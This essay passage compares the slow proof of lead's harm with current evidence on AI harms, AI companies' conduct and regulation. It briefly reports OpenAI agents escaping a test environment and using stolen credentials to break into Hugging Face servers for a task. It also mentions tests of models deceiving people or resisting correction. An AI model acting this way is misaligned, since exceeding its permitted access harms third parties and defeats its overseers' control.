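Herbert Needleman found a way to measure children's past exposure to lead. A blood test shows recent exposure, but the damage to a seven-year-old might have happened years before. Bone stores lead for longer, but nobody could take bone samples from healthy children. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Needleman instead collected the baby teeth that first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns were losing anyway.

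In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman's team compared 58 children who had high lead in their teeth with 100 who had low lead. The high-lead children scored significantly worse on an IQ test, especially its verbal parts, and on tests of attention and speech processing. The team checked 39 other variables, and none of them explained the differences. Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed. These ratings required no medical diagnosis. Problems became more common as the lead in the teeth rose, a dose-response relation at levels that Kehoe's definition of poisoning excluded.

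Needleman's work did not end the argument. Children with more lead may differ from other children in ways that a researcher fails to measure, and critics could always name another such difference. Lead companies and their allies accused Needleman of fraud. According to PBS's *How a doctor discovered U.S. walls were poisonous*, federal investigators cleared him in 1992, finding errors in his papers that did not overturn the results. By then many other researchers had reproduced his results. In Britain, a government committee said in 1980 that it could reach no clear conclusion about small amounts of lead and children's intelligence. As late as 1988, a Medical Research Council group accepted that the statistics fitted a small harmful effect but would not call urban lead levels at the time "definitely harmful".

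The decline of leaded gasoline in the United States provided a natural experiment. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead going into American gasoline fell by half as new cars needed unleaded fuel and federal limits tightened. A national health survey that happened to be testing blood over the same period found that average blood lead fell by 37 per cent, or 5.4 micrograms per decilitre. The fall remained after statisticians adjusted for age, race, income, region, season and city living, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. The experiment had isolated the effect of lead from gasoline, which the appeals court thought almost impossible in 1976.

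Later researchers could study children with far less lead exposure, and the level at which they found harm kept falling. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies in several countries. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, the next 10 micrograms with a loss of 1.9, and the 10 after that with a loss of 1.1. The first few micrograms did the most damage, whereas Kehoe had expected harm to begin only at high doses.

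Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured lead in 47 samples of hair from Utah dating from 1916 to 2024, some of them from family scrapbooks. The average was 60.5 parts per million in the 1960s, 14.9 in the 1980s and 0.5 in the 2020s. The samples are few, and the families had originally joined studies of exceptionally long life. Two large lead smelters near Salt Lake City had also closed by the early 1970s, so the earlier levels cannot be attributed entirely to gasoline. Hair is a good record of exposure, but it mostly picks up lead from its surroundings, and one of the researchers told the University of Utah that it does not record the concentration that reaches the brain.

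American regulators acted before most of this evidence existed. The EPA's health-based cuts of 1973 came six years before Needleman's main study, and *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at relatively low exposure to 1979. The best proof that gasoline was putting lead into people's blood came from removing the lead, so the EPA could never have started the cuts if it had needed that proof first.

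### Five IQ points

A simple calculation shows how a harm can be large even when nobody can identify a victim. Suppose, for illustration, that lead lowers a population's average IQ from 100 to 95. This drop is close to the gap that Needleman and Gee report from the 1979 study, but that study compared children at the two ends of the range of lead exposure, and a whole country's scores would not shift so uniformly.

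IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a score below 70 is a usual criterion for intellectual disability. When the average is 100, that cut-off is two standard deviations below it, and about 2.3 per cent of children score lower. If the average fell to 95, the cut-off would be only 1.67 standard deviations below it, and the share would rise to 4.8 per cent. In a city of 100,000 children, about 2,500 more would score below 70. The share scoring above 130 would drop from 2.3 per cent to 1 per cent.

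If a child scores 68, nobody knows what she would have scored without lead. Her parents, her schooling, an illness in infancy or a bad morning on test day could each account for a few points. Of the 4,800 or so children below 70, about 2,300 would have scored that low without lead, so the chance that lead put her below 70 is roughly even. This is the gap in the law that Greg Wilson complains about. The extra 2,500 children are also only part of the damage. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* notes that relatively few exposed children would cross the line at 70, so a count of those who do leaves out everyone who lost points without crossing it.

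### What lead's critics had to work with

A diffuse harm can still be proved. Researchers measured lead's harm by comparing groups, without needing to identify individual victims.

But those researchers had two advantages that critics of AI lack. Lead does not change, so a finding from one decade still held in the next, whereas AI models and their uses keep changing. Lead also leaves traces in teeth and hair that researchers could measure, but a conversation with a chatbot leaves no such trace in the body.

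The most important difference is that everyone already agreed lead was poisonous at high doses, and Kehoe and Patterson disagreed only about how low a dose could cause harm. There is no amount of AI use that everyone agrees is harmful. Someone who uses AI ten hours a day may be addicted to it, or may be a programmer who uses it for work. So for each kind of harm, a critic of AI has to show that it exists before arguing about how much exposure causes it.

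### The evidence for particular AI harms

The nearest thing to the Bayway deaths is a series of suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, and that November the company denied responsibility in a court filing. Other families brought similar cases. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left the question of cause undecided.

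For an individual case, this evidence is better than anything lead's critics had. The transcripts show what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas no pedestrian could say which car had poisoned him. But they cannot show what the boy would have done without the chatbot, or how often such cases occur. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which at the time meant more than a million people. Many people are suicidal in any week, however, and the figure would look the same whether the chatbot was making them worse or talking them out of it.

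A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), examined 1,686 papers on AI and learning and found only 52, about 3 per cent, that could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when the AI explained things or set them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This is a reasonable basis for worrying about students who have AI do their homework. It gives little support to the claim that AI lowers children's intelligence as lead did, because the results depended so much on how students used the AI.

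A slow influence on opinion that nobody notices sounds like the AI harm closest to lead's. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested for it with 3,160 participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

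This result is fairly reassuring about covert persuasion, at least on one policy over two months. It does not rule out slower effects, and as the IQ example shows, a small average shift can matter in a large population. The result also complicates the idea of a dose. Eight weeks of exposure had far less effect than one conversation, so a researcher who counted hours of use would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

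Researchers cannot establish a dose-response relation for existential risk in advance, because they would need to observe different amounts of harm at different amounts of exposure, and extinction could happen only once. Experiments can show whether today's models deceive people or resist correction, and the results should change how worried people are, but using them to predict extinction requires a large extrapolation. Lead scientists extrapolated from deaths that had already happened to the effects of smaller doses, whereas people who warn of extinction extrapolate from weak systems to much stronger ones that nobody has built. Those people may be right, but they cannot show it with the methods used in the lead studies.

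### Looking for AI's blood test

Companies' usage records are the obvious candidate for measuring exposure to AI, as blood tests measure exposure to lead. They can show how long someone used a model, at what hour, and what the user and the model wrote. In some ways that is much more informative than a blood test, which gives a single number. But the companies hold the records, and outside researchers need their permission to use them. The records also measure exposure, not harm, so researchers would have to link them to school results or medical files, which raises obvious privacy problems. Researchers would also have to sort uses by kind, because time spent doesn't distinguish an hour of asking for explanations from an hour of copying answers.

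A harder problem is finding people to compare the users with. Kehoe went as far as Mexico and still failed to find an unexposed group. People who avoid AI today are unusual in other ways, and they are still exposed to it when they read text it wrote or sit in classrooms where other students use it. The closest equivalent of Patterson's ice is the record from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as exam results, essays and surveys. But the pandemic closed schools in the years just before that, which also affected how much children learned. It would be sensible to collect baselines now for uses of AI that are still rare.

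Researchers who study AI have a great advantage over those who studied lead, because they can run randomized trials. It would be unethical to give children lead, but a researcher can ask a random half of a class to use a chatbot for a term. Velez and his colleagues ran a similar trial and got an answer in eight weeks. Such trials work well for effects that appear quickly, but they are much less useful for effects that take ten years, because by then the model tested will be long out of use.

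The best way to demonstrate slower effects may be to study a policy that cuts exposure in some places and not in others, as the removal of lead did over time. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. Because New York's ban leaves out high-school students, researchers could compare how the two age groups' results change from before the ban to after it. Los Angeles has no such group, so researchers would have to compare its students with those in other districts.

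Students can still use AI at home, however, so a ban at school may barely reduce their total use. The studies of blood lead worked because researchers could see that exposure had fallen before they looked for effects. Anyone evaluating the school bans would first need to check whether students' AI use had fallen. If scores stay flat, AI may have been harmless, or students may just have kept using it on their phones.

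## Whether AI companies behave as the lead industry did

A company can behave badly over a product that later proves harmless, so people can judge the conduct of AI companies before anyone knows how much harm AI does. Ethyl and its partners paid for the research on their own product, denied that it endangered the public, and insisted on proof of harm before any restriction. AI companies also pay for much of the research on AI, but the heads of several say publicly that their products could be catastrophic.

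### Who pays for the research, and who gets access

Technology companies fund research throughout the field of AI. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science professors they looked at had worked for or taken money from a big technology company.

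Readers cannot always see these ties. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked governments to require strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The researchers later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

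AI research is far less concentrated than lead research was when Kehoe had a near-monopoly on it. Universities, charities and government institutes all study AI, and anyone with an internet connection can test a public model.

AI companies have more control over access than over funding. Outsiders cannot see most of what the companies know about training data, internal tests and how people use the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, cites an index that scored the major developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 per cent for the effects of their models on the world. The last score matters most for a comparison with lead, because nobody independent measured leaded gasoline's effects on the public in the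 1920s.

AI companies also have reasons to disclose little about the dangers of their systems. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the fault but never publicly explained its cause. Casper and colleagues write that lawyers commonly advise companies not to record the dangers they notice, because a company can lose a court case over such documents. A company that follows this advice has little to disclose later, much as the Ethyl partners had little to disclose in 1925.

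Kehoe influenced regulators because he had nearly all the data. If AI companies supplied a similar share of the evidence, it might show in the public comments that American agencies invite when they consider new rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources cited in each. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses often cited their own work, as did the other groups.

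The researchers found little support for the idea that companies use these comments alone to swamp regulators with technical information. The result is narrow because they counted citations without checking whether any comment changed a rule, and companies can also exert influence through lobbyists, press coverage and testimony before Congress. Still, businesses cited less evidence than every other group except private individuals, which is awkward for an industry that calls for evidence-based policy.

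Critics have raised similar doubts about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which is supposed to be independent. Its 40 members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The panel has named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel did not disclose the amounts or publish declarations of its members' interests, though they add that this is "not evidence of capture". They also note that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but itself relies on developers' evidence. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI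 and Anthropic.

Kehoe's laboratory found its funders' product safe, whereas this panel warned in July that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). This difference is reassuring only if alarm about AI does not also benefit the companies, and some of the panel's critics think it does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

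In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he did it. The three wrote in a public letter that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics.

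Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to punish leaks, especially leaks about security, but it could also use a rule against leaks to get rid of critics. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could be true even if its account is accurate.

In 1924 the Bureau of Mines agreed to send Ethyl its drafts for approval, and the public had no other study to read. Today people can read METR's report and the researchers' letter. But OpenAI chose the investigator and set the terms on which OpenAI staff could talk to the investigator, so outside scrutiny still depended on the company's cooperation.

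### Announcing the danger

Ethyl's spokesmen told the public that nobody had shown any danger from leaded exhaust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic does nearly the opposite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his 38-page essay of January 2026 warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention. In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said AI companies that kept quiet about the risks could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making these decisions, and Fortune (2025) reports that he called for more regulation. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answers the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can already verify some of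 his claims, while others depend on the future.

AlgorithmWatch sees such warnings as a new version of the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and chose to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. In March 2023, several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the company heads' warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States.

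The warnings came at a convenient time, but that is weak evidence that anyone planned it, and AlgorithmWatch itself doubts there was a secret agreement. European legislators also passed their AI Act in 2024 despite the talk of extinction.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks the suspicion that AI companies warn about AI's dangers for their own gain is plainly false. He answers three versions of it: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or hoping for rules that shut out smaller rivals. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or higher. Amodei was already discussing the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when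 he did not work in technology.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell a product. It does not show how a company acts on a sincere fear once it has investors, and Alexander's own material includes an example. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Alexander also lists people who gave up large sums to leave AI companies, such as Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Their departures suggest that the warnings are sincere, but they are also evidence against the companies.

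### Who gets the blame

After the deaths at Bayway, the makers of TEL blamed the workers. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that talk of AI escaping human control similarly shifts the blame from the company to the model. The UN panel had treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their makers did not intend. Tucker and his co-authors reply that the system worked as OpenAI had built it: the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it, and left the rules weak or unenforced. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

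The criticism is partly unfair to the panel, because its members wrote that such behaviour follows from companies' choices about training, access and controls. A model can be hard to control and its developer careless at the same time. A company that runs a system it cannot control is still responsible for what happens, so "loss of control" should not excuse it.

Tucker and his co-authors want to rely more on legal liability. The panel's members accept that liability can shift costs onto those responsible, but they think causation is hard to prove, reasonable care is hard to define, and losses could be too large for one company to pay. Proving causation was also the main difficulty for people harmed by lead.

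### Warning people and carrying on

The public is better off when a company warns of its product's dangers than when it denies them. The 1925 conference might have gone differently if Kettering and Howard had told the attendees what they knew about benzene and alcohol. Legislators who hear an AI executive describe a serious risk of disaster can at least act on it.

A company that warns people of a danger and carries on has a weaker defence than one that denies the danger. Midgley may have believed that leaded gasoline was safe, but an executive who has published a long essay on the dangers of his product cannot claim to believe it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore needed an explanation other than denial. Courts can also treat knowledge of a risk harshly. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost, as an example of internal documents being used against a company.

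A warning also protects people less when they cannot act on it. A smoker who reads the warning on a packet can stop smoking, but Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

AI companies' best defense is that one company stopping alone would achieve little. Ethyl could not have said this, because it controlled the supply of TEL, and when the makers suspended distribution in May 1925, they took it off the market. If Anthropic stopped developing AI, its rivals in the United States and China would continue, and Amodei has argued that the companies must slow down together. This defense is somewhat persuasive for dangers that a rival would create anyway, but it does not excuse a company for how its own chatbot answers a suicidal teenager, or for a test environment that its agents could break out of.

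### The case for waiting

The argument over how much evidence a government needs before it acts came up in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said policy had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

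Others have made a fuller case for waiting. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

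These arguments are better than Kehoe's in some ways. Most of the people making them do not sell AI, although Casado's firm invests in it. AI also has many more uses than TEL, so a mistaken ban would do more harm. The seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence also asked for incident reports and monitoring, whereas Kehoe was content for his own laboratory to do the research.

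Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. Process regulation requires developers to follow certain procedures, such as registering a model, assessing its risks and reporting accidents, much as a food company must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

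The 1926 expert committee had little evidence, so its decision not to recommend a ban on leaded gasoline was defensible. The worse failure was that nobody was required to carry out the further studies it asked for. A law requiring independent measurements of lead in city air and in people's blood would have cost Ethyl very little, and the measurements might have shown in the 1930s what the Public Health Service found in 1961.

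Developers may object that paperwork is a burden and leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the paper's list. They also say that evidence-based policy is supposed to work this way, with legislators going further if the information persuades them to. By their count in February 2025, the United States fully met one of the paper's 15 goals and the European Union nine.

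### What tobacco and oil add to the comparison

After his veto, Newsom asked for the expert study that became the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues draw their warnings from the tobacco and oil industries, which knew more than they admitted. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied to keep the 1966 federal warning label to one weak line. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled the warming well while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose what they know and that outsiders should check it. They add that they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

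Disclosure would have helped less with leaded gasoline. A law that opened the Ethyl partners' files in 1925 would have shown what they knew about alternative fuels but little about lead in the streets. When a harm is slow and diffuse, someone has to be required to research it before there is much to disclose.

### Three years and fifty

Just over fifty years passed between the first sale of leaded gasoline and the EPA's 1973 order to cut its lead content on health grounds. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, less than three years later, in September 2025. Judging by those dates, governments have acted far more quickly on AI.

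But the comparison is too favorable to AI companies, because the early response to lead was also fast. Within three years of the first sale of leaded gasoline, two cities and a state had banned it and a federal committee had reported on it. That response failed because the committee's conditions were not binding, and the federal government then did almost nothing for decades.

The American state laws on AI do at least bind the companies, though Congress has passed no equivalent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty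 of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits.

These rules mostly require companies to disclose, report and submit to audits, whereas the lead rules reduced the amount of lead in gasoline and eventually removed it. The AI rules also suit sudden disasters better than slow harm. A company can report a break-in by AI agents within 72 hours, but a gradual decline in children's writing would never count as an incident.

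The federal government has taken AI models off the market once, without a statute written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues call such interventions reckless, because officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion. The EPA's lead rules took far longer, but the agency had to give its reasons in public and defend them in court.
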